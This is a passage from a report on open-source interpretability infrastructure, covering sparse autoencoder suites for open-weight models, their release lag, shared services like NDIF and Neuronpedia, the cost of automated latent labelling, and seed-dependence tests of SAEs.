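Neither release lag nor a count of releases distinguishes a single SAE from a whole suite. Karvonen's SAEs for two of Alibaba's older models, shown on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-8B* and *Qwen3-14B* pages, have about 65,000 latents each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, contains 544 SAEs. Multiplying the width of each by the number of layers gives about 37 million latents, as many as 568 of Karvonen's SAEs.

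Google's second suite is larger still. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release post, lists ten models, a base and a chat version of each of five sizes of Gemma 3. Every layer of every model has SAEs at three places, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000, and at two levels of sparsity. Just one place per layer, at the larger width and one level of sparsity, comes to 376 SAEs with about 99 million latents, based on the layer counts usually given for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia's search tool covers 50 million latents and other directions from all sources combined.

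| Release | Producer | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | at least 99 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | 37 million |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | over 30 million |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University | 21 million |
| Code suite for Qwen3.8-27B | unnamed uploader | 2.6 million |
| One of Karvonen's SAEs | individual | 65,000 |

The two companies account for about nine-tenths of the latents in the table. These totals exaggerate how many different concepts the suites contain, because neighbouring layers overlap. *Qwen-Scope* also has two SAEs for every layer of its five dense models (those that aren't mixtures of experts), one using 50 latents per token and the other 100. Many latents in Google's chat SAEs will also be near copies of those in the base SAEs they started from. Any plausible correction for this overlap would still leave the individuals' releases much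 smaller than the company suites.

Fudan's Llama Scope is the main exception to company dominance. According to a comparison by He and colleagues, it covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B at four positions and two widths, for a total of 256 decompositions. It was also trained on public text, whereas Google and the Qwen team used their companies' private data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the training to check whether a latent reflects the model or the SAE's training text, which they can't do with the company suites.

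Companies don't necessarily coordinate any better than outsiders do. At Alibaba, He and colleagues work in a different part of the company from the Qwen team, and the two groups trained their own SAEs on some of the same Qwen3 sizes at about the same time. The suites complement each other, since the Qwen team mostly used base models and one place per layer, while He's group used chat models and three places. He's group had not released its weights when the paper appeared, but promised them "in the coming months".

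Researchers who rely on company suites also depend on the company's continued interest. Google's team had already made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2, and a third suite is not guaranteed. The team still hoped Gemma Scope 2 would be useful to others, and McDougall and colleagues believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

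### How long after a model's release

Neuronpedia lists 40 models, of which Google developed 18 and Alibaba 12. Only Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have more than 32 billion parameters. Outsiders mostly study models whose developers release small versions. Google and Alibaba have also supplied the largest suites of decompositions.

To measure release lag, we need the date of each model's first public decomposition. These dates are easy to find for the company suites. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* also has a date, 10 January 2025. It offers SAEs for one layer of each model, layer 50 of the 70B and layer 19 of the 8B.

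The individuals' releases are harder to date. Neuronpedia's list seems to run from newest to oldest, which would place Arditi's SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b between August and November 2025. Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski's SAEs for Olmo 3 and Chanin's own for Gemma 4 would then come after Qwen-Scope, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page dates to May 2026. *Gemma 4 SAEs* covers at least one layer of the 31-billion-parameter model, with 131,000 latents. Chanin's page was up before Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens in early July.

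| Model | Released | First public decomposition | Lag | Producer | Largest model and layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month | Google DeepMind | 9B, every layer; 27B, a few layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 or earlier | up to 3 months | Fudan University | 8B, every layer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | January 2025 | 1 month | Goodfire | 70B, one layer |
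| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | Google DeepMind | 27B, every layer |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | August to November 2025 | up to 3 months | Arditi | 20B, number of layers unclear |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | none known | still growing | Goodfire, apparently unreleased | one layer |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | May to July 2026 | 5 to 8 months | Chanin, Cywinski | 32B, apparently one SAE |
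| Qwen3.5, first SAE | February 2026 | March 2026 | 1 month | Kroonen AI | 9B, one layer |
| Qwen3.5, first suite | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Alibaba | 27B and 35B, every layer |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | May to July 2026 | 1 to 3 months | Chanin | 31B, at least one layer |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | none known | still growing | none | none |

Some of these lags are probably overestimates. People often upload an SAE to Hugging Face before it appears on Neuronpedia, and the table would miss an early upload that nobody noticed. Karvonen's SAEs reached Neuronpedia in April 2026, about a year after Alibaba released the Qwen3 models. But two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, had released transcoders for another Qwen3 model in August 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page.

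For models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the usual lag is one to three months, with no clear sign of it growing. The lag was longer for Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. By this measure, open work keeps pace with open-weight models, but the shortest lags mostly come from SAEs on a single layer. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, another one-layer upload, illustrates how thin early coverage can be. It compares itself with Kroonen AI's SAE from March and still claims several firsts for Qwen3.5, including the first SAE of its type at its position within a layer.

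Developers have a head start because they can train SAEs before they release the model. Google published the smallest Gemma 2 model and Gemma Scope on the same day. It didn't repeat this with Gemma 3, so developers don't always use their early access.

Olmo 3 is the most surprising row. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, developed Olmo 3 as a fully open model, so researchers could trace a latent back to the training data, which is impossible with Gemma or Qwen. Fully open models would be the most informative to decompose, but they don't have the best suites. Neuronpedia has only two public entries for Olmo 3, both by individuals, and each appears to be a single SAE.

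### The largest open-weight models

Coverage gets much worse above 70 billion parameters. The largest models that *Qwen-Scope* decomposes are a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 35 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Alibaba hasn't published a decomposition of its most capable open-weight model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, though it has the hardware to do so and the previous section's estimates suggest that the cost would be small compared with training the model.

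Goodfire has gone furthest in this range. In 2025, its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. One was for general reasoning and the other for mathematics. Goodfire called them the first public SAEs for any model of that size. Because most independent researchers couldn't run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. Researchers can use these to look up what a latent responds to, but without running R1 they can't test it on new text or change the activations.

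The experiments in the post give a reason to study large reasoning models directly. Steering R1 from the beginning of its monologue failed, so Goodfire had to wait until R1 had written a standard opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some latents, steering harder made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen either effect in models that don't reason at length. The evidence is limited because the researchers hadn't checked systematically how often the effects occur or why. The Fudan team chose a less expensive model to study, and Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* hosts its SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Researchers need to check whether this small model shares R1's odd responses to steering before they use it as a substitute.

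Goodfire doesn't appear to have released the SAE it trained on Kimi K2 Thinking, and Neuronpedia doesn't list the model. Outsiders therefore need to train their own SAE to check or build on Goodfire's published findings.

DeepSeek V4 is further behind. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Neuronpedia lists V4-Flash, but none of the 35 releases is an SAE for it. The site also lists models that it supports only with other tools, such as Qwen3.6-27B. For V4-Flash, that tool is most likely the Jacobian lens.

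A Jacobian lens uses a model's gradients to estimate which words an activation is pushing it towards. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) applied one to a Qwen model that was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens's top word was "spiders", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Fitting a lens takes little data. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* used at most 3,200 tokens, in 25 passages of up to 128 each, compared with billions for a typical SAE.

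This makes it much easier to keep up. Within a week of launching the lens in July 2026, Neuronpedia had versions ready for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and was asking for contributions for larger ones. Another uploader's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin (2026) reported in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the attention-head viewer covered over 36,000 heads in 37 models about a month after Anthropic described it. But a lens can only show concepts that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, and a head viewer shows where a model moves information rather than what the information means. Neither gives researchers a list of latents they can search for something unexpected.

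### How far behind the closed frontier

Release lag starts when an open-weight model comes out, and by then closed models have usually had similar abilities for some time. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The two estimates measure nearly the same gap, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. It seems reasonable to assume that open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, and by more in bad periods.

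DeepSeek R1 shows how the wait for a comparable open model adds to the wait for its SAEs. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with roughly equal performance on standard tests, and Goodfire released SAEs for R1 in April. Outsiders could therefore decompose a model comparable to o1 about seven months after o1's preview and four months after its full release.

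The delay is longer for Qwen3.5. Alibaba's suite came three months after the models and covers those of 27 to 35 billion parameters, but not the 397-billion-parameter model. If that larger model was three to seven months behind the closed frontier, a suite for it released at the same time would have been six to ten months behind. For the smaller models, a better guide is another Epoch estimate, from 2025, that the best models able to run on a single consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier in a year or less. Adding three months gives a total delay of up to about 15 months.

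These figures come from benchmarks, and small models often do better on benchmarks than in everyday use, so the real gap may be wider. A delay of 15 months hardly affects research on how models represent languages or do arithmetic. It matters much more if a new kind of deception first appears in a closed model, since outsiders might have to wait over a year for a well-covered model that behaves the same way, and closed models would have changed by then.

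### People, computing and money

A fairly small team can build a suite. Eight people built the first Gemma Scope, with two advisers. *Qwen-Scope* has 18 authors, Llama Scope has 12, and Goodfire credited six people for its Llama SAEs. Author lists are a crude measure of team size because they leave out engineers and include people who contributed very little. But the Fudan team behind Llama Scope was about the same size as the company teams, so a university group doesn't need an unusually large staff to produce a comparable suite.

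In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide, including those in companies, worked full-time on technical AI safety research. Only some of them work on interpretability. The field is small enough that a few experienced people changing jobs can noticeably affect what outsiders can do.

Several outside researchers have moved to AI companies. Hoagy Cunningham led the five-person outside project that published SAEs just before Anthropic did in 2023. Eight months later, he co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Callum McDougall also co-wrote that paper and later led Gemma Scope 2 at Google. Wes Gurnee published interpretability research at MIT before leading the work on the Jacobian lens at Anthropic. Bloom instead left Neuronpedia for the British government's AI Security Institute.

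Older evidence shows the same movement across AI research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Company researchers still contribute to outside research by supervising fellows and writing papers with outsiders, such as SAE Bench. But what they learn about closed models stays with their employer unless the employer agrees to publish it.

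Academics also have few GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days*. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. Only around a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, the leading chip at the time. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become rarer in compute-intensive research and that academics were increasingly building on models from industry. Both studies are old for this field, and access may have improved since.

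A university with eight GPUs could train an SAE with 65,000 latents for each of the 32 layers of Olmo 3 7B, using a billion tokens. By the previous section's formulas, and at the speed of Goodfire's harvest, this would take less than two days, though older chips, failed runs and slow disks might extend it to a few weeks. Nobody seems to have published such a suite, so hardware probably isn't the main obstacle for models of this size. A more likely obstacle is that training a standard suite takes a lot of engineering and earns little academic credit, because the method is no longer new and most of the benefit goes to other people.

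For the largest models, money matters more. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, planned to give about $40 million over five months for technical safety work on 21 topics, with interpretability only one part of that work. Goodfire raised $150 million in a single round in February 2026. A Gemma Scope-style suite for Kimi K2 would cost roughly $1.8 million, which is a much bigger share of the grant programme than of Goodfire's round, though the comparison is a little unfair because Goodfire has to build a business with its money. A funder could pay for one such suite fairly easily if it considered that more valuable than several smaller projects.

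## Volunteer work and shared infrastructure

An SAE isn't much use on its own. Somebody also has to work out what each latent responds to, keep the model running so that others can experiment on it, and write the software for both. The case for open, distributed research is strongest for this kind of work, because a public project could in principle draw on thousands of people, each doing a small part without asking permission. Several projects have tried this, with mixed results.

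### A game for explaining neurons

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, soon after OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 Small, one of its early language models. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site used OpenAI's data and code and grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players explained what made a neuron fire, and a language model scored their explanations. Lin hoped to use the explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

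Lin doesn't say how the scoring worked, but OpenAI's method was simulation, in which a language model predicts the neuron's firing on each token from the explanation alone. This is the correlation test that Cunningham and colleagues used on their latents.

EleutherAI gave an example in July 2024 of how this can go wrong. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". In "please don't stop now", it might fire with strengths 0, 0, 8 and 0. If a player's explanation is "the word stop", the language model might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a perfect correlation of 1. But the explanation is too broad, because it also predicts firing on "the bus stop". The score falls only if the test includes text like that, and simulation tests have mostly used passages on which the neuron fires.

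Half of the players' explanations beat GPT-4's, which is roughly what we would expect if a typical player were only about as good as GPT-4. A crowd's advantage is that several people can try the same neuron. If three players each have an even chance of beating GPT-4, at least one will succeed seven times out of eight. This assumes that their chances are independent, which is optimistic. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so no short explanation will fit them well, whoever writes it.

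The crowd was also small for the task. GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 neurons, so 10,000 explanations could cover at most 27% of them, and far fewer if players often chose the same neurons.

Lin closed the game in early 2024. He writes that it served only one part of one research question and that he wanted to help more researchers. SAEs probably made the decision easier, since their latents were easier to explain than neurons and far too numerous for players to get through. Under Joseph Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia became a place to host SAEs, search their latents and steer models with them. By March 2025 the site held over 50 million explanations, about 5,000 times as many as the players had written, so language models must have produced nearly all of them.

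### How a language model labels latents

EleutherAI's open-source pipeline automates the players' job. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

The pipeline begins by running the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recording where each latent fires. The choice of text strongly affects how many latents fire. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never fired, and 30% fired 200 times or fewer. When the researchers switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Latents that never fire get no label, and they could easily include one for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

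Next, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each on which the latent fired and writes a short explanation of what the latent does. The passages have the relevant tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explanation tends to be too narrow if all 40 passages come from the latent's strongest firings. Choosing passages from across the whole range makes it cover more of what the latent does, but it can become too vague.

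The last step is scoring, and the researchers recommend two tests in particular. In *detection*, the language model reads an explanation and several passages and picks out the ones where the latent fires. In *fuzzing*, every passage has some tokens marked, and the language model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Suppose the explanation for the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" is "refusing to give up". This explanation might do well on detection, because passages containing "don't stop" are often about not giving up. It would do worse on fuzzing, because it doesn't indicate which word should be marked.

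Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation because they need one answer per passage instead of a number for every token. They also agree with human judgement about as well as simulation does. People rated 81 explanations against real passages, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Neither test fully solves the "bus stop" problem. The passages on which a latent doesn't fire are selected at random, so few will contain the word "stop". EleutherAI found a sign of this in 2024, when it asked a language model to write new sentences that fitted each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences didn't make the latent fire.

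The pipeline also has trouble with latents that affect what the model writes next. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a latent that fires just before the number 8. With an older method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". Neuronpedia's newer method also shows the labelling model which tokens come next and which ones the latent makes more likely, and the label became "say 8". The new label is much more useful for tracing how a model reached an answer.

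EleutherAI reported that machine labels were similar to human ones. This is less certain than it appears from the scores, because the comparison used only one person, who labelled 35 latents, while the language models labelled 350.

### What 262,000 labels cost

EleutherAI used the pipeline to label SAEs with about 262,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B and released the labels through Neuronpedia. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million explanations at $200. Scoring costs more because their estimate includes 100 passages for each latent. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

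The savings depend on which older method is used for comparison. Simulation with the same Llama model would cost $3,600 per 100,000 latents, about six times as much as detection. That price assumes a shortcut that needs the probabilities of prompt tokens, which companies with the best closed models don't provide. Without the shortcut, simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,000. EleutherAI's headline figure from July 2024 was $1,300 to interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. EleutherAI's scoring prices covered only five passages per latent, so a more careful check would have cost more.

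To compare this with human labour, we need to know how long a person takes. Suppose it takes five minutes to write an explanation, and ten seconds to judge each of 100 passages when scoring it. At $20 an hour, the costs for 262,144 latents are:

| Method | Writing the explanations | Scoring them on 100 passages each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, detection and fuzzing | $52 | $3,300 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simulation without the shortcut | not included | $574,000 |
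| People, detection only | $437,000 | $1.5 million |

Writing explanations for 262,144 latents by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 21,800 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. A thousand volunteers giving an hour a week could finish in five months. But Distill's Circuits channel had only about 20 active members out of 300, and 20 people giving five hours a week would need more than four years. The work also grows with the number of SAEs, and Gemma Scope alone has over 400. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests, a language model running on one workstation graphics card took about three seconds per explanation, so it could write all 262,144 in nine and a half days. Even if people needed only one minute per latent, the model would still be more than a thousand times cheaper.

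Scoring may also have become cheaper since then. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) puts detection at $58, compared with an estimated $588, the same amount Paulo and colleagues gave for 100,000 latents. The paper also compares real explanations with shuffled ones on 50 latents. Balanced accuracy was 0.80 with real explanations and 0.50, which is chance level, with shuffled ones, so the scorer did depend on the explanation in this test.

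Outsiders no longer need a crowd to label latents, and a single academic group can afford to label a whole SAE. Companies can use the same methods, so this doesn't put outsiders ahead, but labelling would otherwise have favoured whoever could hire the most people. Volunteers' time now seems better spent checking the few labels that a safety claim depends on.

### Sharing a large model

Labelling needs only ordinary access to a language model, which many companies sell by the token. Changing a model's activations requires either a service that gives access to its internals or a private copy of the model. Running a private copy of one of the largest models takes more GPUs than many academics can get. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs, keeps copies of large open-weight models running so that many researchers can share them.

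Researchers use it through NNsight, a Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a strength of 10 while the model completes "The truth is the". She writes a few lines of ordinary code that select the neurons, set their values and save the output. NNsight records each operation, without running it yet, in an *intervention graph*, a kind of flow chart that also shows where the experiment reads from and writes to the model.

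NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server runs the prompt through the model layer by layer, carries out the researcher's operations at the specified points, and continues with the changed values. It returns only the results she asked to save. In this example, the change makes the model reverse its meaning and write something like "lie" instead of "truth". The main restriction is that an experiment can't use a result from a later layer to change an earlier one in the same pass, because that would create a loop.

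Sending a graph instead of a whole program makes it safer to share a model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF's users can make only temporary changes to the model's computation, and one user's changes don't affect another's results.

Petals, an earlier project, relies more directly on volunteers, who contribute their own GPUs over the internet. Each GPU runs a few of the model's layers, and the activations pass from one machine to the next. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed the activations. With Petals, the researcher has to download the activations, change them and send them back.

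A rough calculation shows why that takes so long. Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 numbers per token at each layer, so the activations for 32 prompts of 20 tokens take up 21 megabytes per layer. The network in the test ran at about 60 megabytes per second, so sending them takes a third of a second in each direction. An experiment that changes 50 layers would spend over half a minute moving data, while its intervention graph would probably be small enough to send almost instantly.

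There was room for such a service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, even though much better open-weight models were available by then. They suggest that hardware and engineering were part of the reason. Some researchers probably chose small models because they are easier to understand, and a shared server wouldn't change that.

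### What the NDIF grant pays for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024. According to HigherGov's copy of the award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, and the award runs until 30 April 2028. The grant also pays for software development and a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF planned to use DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois described in NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The full grant would buy five Gemma Scope-style suites for Kimi K2 at the earlier estimate of $1.8 million each.

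Access to NDIF is free. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models, and NDIF's *Get Started* mentions versions of DeepSeek R1. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists the full R1 and gives the hardware as one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four older A40s each. These details are less certain because the copy is unofficial, but they are plausible. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for either R1 (about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter) or Llama 3.1 405B (810 gigabytes at two), but not both at once. The copied page marks both models "warm" and two smaller ones "hot", which presumably means NDIF loads the large ones on request.

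By October 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was more than two years old and R1 was 21 months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, wouldn't fit on the H200 node even at one byte per parameter. NDIF has therefore given outsiders access to very large models, but not the newest ones. It can't host closed models without their developers' cooperation.

NDIF claims users at more than 100 universities and labs, and according to the copied page, over 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight. That count includes papers by researchers who ran NNsight on their own machines, where it works just as well with small models. A better measure of how much the shared hardware is used would be the number of papers that studied the 405-billion-parameter Llama or the full R1 through NDIF, which is probably much lower.

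### Shared software

Open software saves each group from writing the same code. SAELens, a library Chanin maintains, gives researchers common code for training SAEs and loading those others have released. A student can start with a working training program instead of spending weeks writing one, and anyone who knows the library can then use the student's SAE.

The circuit-tracer library, which uses Anthropic's method, does something similar for tracing computations. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic fellows, and Neuronpedia, an independent website, worked with them and Anthropic to put it online. Anyone can type in a prompt, without needing a GPU, and a few seconds later get an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced one another and the model's next word. By mid-June 2025 users had made almost 5,000 of these graphs. At first the site could make them only for Gemma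 2 2B, because it relied on Google's transcoders for that model, but people could upload graphs for other models, and researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI did.

Speed matters more as models get larger. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NNsight and three other libraries all took about a third of a second to run the same experiment on 32 prompts. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports much bigger differences for large models. Neuronpedia built interp-engine to run its own site and released the code in August 2026. Lin claims that on DeepSeek V4-Flash it has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers, the standard library for running open-weight models. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, it ran about seven times faster and produced the same outputs.

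These are the developer's own benchmarks, and Transformers is a weak baseline because it wasn't built to serve large models quickly. The 40-fold figure is for total throughput, which usually benefits from handling many requests together, so a researcher running one experiment at a time would probably see a gain closer to sevenfold. Still, the improvement is similar in kind to what Goodfire got on Kimi K2 by building on SGLang. Lin's team built interp-engine on vLLM, a comparable open-source program. Standard vLLM lets researchers read activations at only one kind of location, and interp-engine extends this to 34 kinds. If its speed carries over to harvesting, outsiders will get for free much of the engineering that Goodfire's harvest required.

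Lin's team also compared its outputs with those of other software on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other programs. Few academic groups would have time for this, and an unnoticed error in a widely used library could affect many papers.

### Which jobs volunteers can divide

A job divides well when each part is useful alone, needs little equipment and is easy for someone else to check. The Neuronpedia game met all three conditions, because players could work on one neuron at a time in a browser and the scoring was automatic. Other interpretability work varies a great deal:

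| Job | Smallest useful part | What a contributor needs | Can volunteers divide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling latents | One latent | A browser | Yes, but language models are far cheaper |
| Training SAEs on small models | One layer | One GPU | Yes |
| Training SAEs on the largest open-weight models | One layer | One GPU and tens of terabytes of activations | Partly |
| Repeating or testing a published result | One experiment | One GPU or free NDIF access | Yes |
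| Improving shared software | One fix | A laptop | Yes, if maintainers have time to check it |
| Training a cross-layer transcoder on a large model | The whole transcoder | Hundreds of linked GPUs | No |
| Hosting the largest models for experiments | One complete copy | Eight or more linked GPUs | No |
| White-box work on a closed model | One experiment | The developer's permission | No |

Volunteers could divide a large model by layer, but producing and distributing the activations would be difficult. Suppose 61 volunteers each train an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Kimi K2, using 3 billion tokens. By the earlier formulas, each SAE would take about three and a half days on one GPU at Goodfire's speed, so the group could finish training within a week. But somebody with at least eight GPUs would first have to harvest the activations, and each volunteer would then have to download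 43 terabytes, which takes four days on a gigabit connection. The downloads would total 2.6 petabytes.

If the host charges $50 per terabyte, a typical price for a commercial cloud, the downloads would cost $130,000. Renting GPUs where the data is stored and training all 61 SAEs there would cost about $16,000. Some hosts charge nothing for downloads, and compression would reduce the cost, but unless the transfers are nearly free, it makes more sense for volunteers to donate money than computing time.

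A cross-layer transcoder is even harder to divide. Its latents write to many layers, so each volunteer's error depends on other volunteers' weights, and they would have to exchange updates at every training step. A transcoder for Kimi K2 with 131,000 latents per layer would have about 1.8 trillion weights, more than the model itself. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so this would take 29 terabytes, or more than 360 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. If the transcoder were limited to a few layers, as Google also did, one well-equipped group could train it, but scattered volunteers still couldn't share the training.

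Software contributions face a different limit, the time available to review them. In June 2025 Lin thanked three outside contributors for their code and apologised for a backlog of unreviewed submissions. His team had been busy launching the circuit-tracing tool. New volunteers add to the work of the few people who know the code well enough to check it, at least until some of the newcomers become reviewers themselves. AI coding agents may ease the shortage of programmers. Lin says his team built interp-engine with AI assistance, and he expects many people to use it through agents. But agents also make it easier to submit code, so they could lengthen the review queue.

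### How fragile the shared projects are

Much outside research depends on a few people. Lin was the only person working full-time on Neuronpedia when it relaunched in 2024, and Bloom, who set its new direction, has since left. Chanin maintains SAELens while finishing a doctorate. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer during a temporary fellowship. Any of these projects could slow down a lot if one person took another job.

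The funding is temporary too. Neuronpedia relaunched with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lin also thanks two other philanthropic funds, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy paid for EleutherAI's work on automated interpretation, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing. NDIF has the longest guarantee of the three, but its award ends in 2028. Research grants usually reward new results, whereas these projects mainly need someone to keep old software working with new models.

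There is less evidence that the companies whose models outsiders study fund this work directly. Lin lists OpenAI's Superalignment team among Neuronpedia's most important contributors but doesn't say whether it gave money, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. He describes Anthropic as a collaborator, not a funder. The companies have more influence through the methods they publish. Of the nine tools in Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, five use methods from Anthropic or its fellows: circuit tracing, the attention-head viewer, the Jacobian lens, Natural Language Autoencoders and the Assistant Axis. Outsiders benefit from getting these methods quickly, but an independent project's engineers spend much of their time on whatever a company has decided to publish. A company is also unlikely to publish the method that would embarrass it most.

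Publishing code and data protects some of this work. Lin's team stopped most new development for two months to prepare Neuronpedia's code and over four terabytes of data for release, so another group could rebuild the site if it closed. NDIF's server code is also public. The running services would be harder to replace. Neuronpedia was handling up to 100,000 automated requests a day by June 2025, and somebody has to pay for the GPUs that process them. For NDIF, renting only the eight GPUs needed for its largest models would cost about $210,000 a year at $3 per GPU-hour, not counting staff to maintain them.

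## Independent tests of published decompositions

Anyone who can download a decomposition can also check it. Since the start of 2025, several groups, most of them outside the large companies, have tested whether each SAE latent is one of the model's own concepts, which is easy to assume from the labels on Neuronpedia. The results are mostly bad for SAEs.

### Different SAEs find different latents

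A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs uncover concepts that exist in the model, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

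They then paired the latents of the two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

Only 42% of the latents passed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 on detection, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

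So if a researcher searches an SAE for a latent about deception and finds none, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. The overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds was larger for an older type of SAE and with longer training, but smaller for SAEs with more latents. The latents that fired most often were more likely to appear in every SAE, so the uncertainty is greatest for rare concepts.

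Paulo and Belrose also learned privately from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Other researchers had reported that latents from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 match well, and the shared seed probably explains some of that. Outsiders can't repeat Google's training with new seeds to find out how much, because Google trained the suite on private text.

An SAE's width matters as well as its seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any width yields a unique, complete list of concepts that can't be divided further. The eight authors included researchers at Durham University, Decode Research and Apollo Research. They compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

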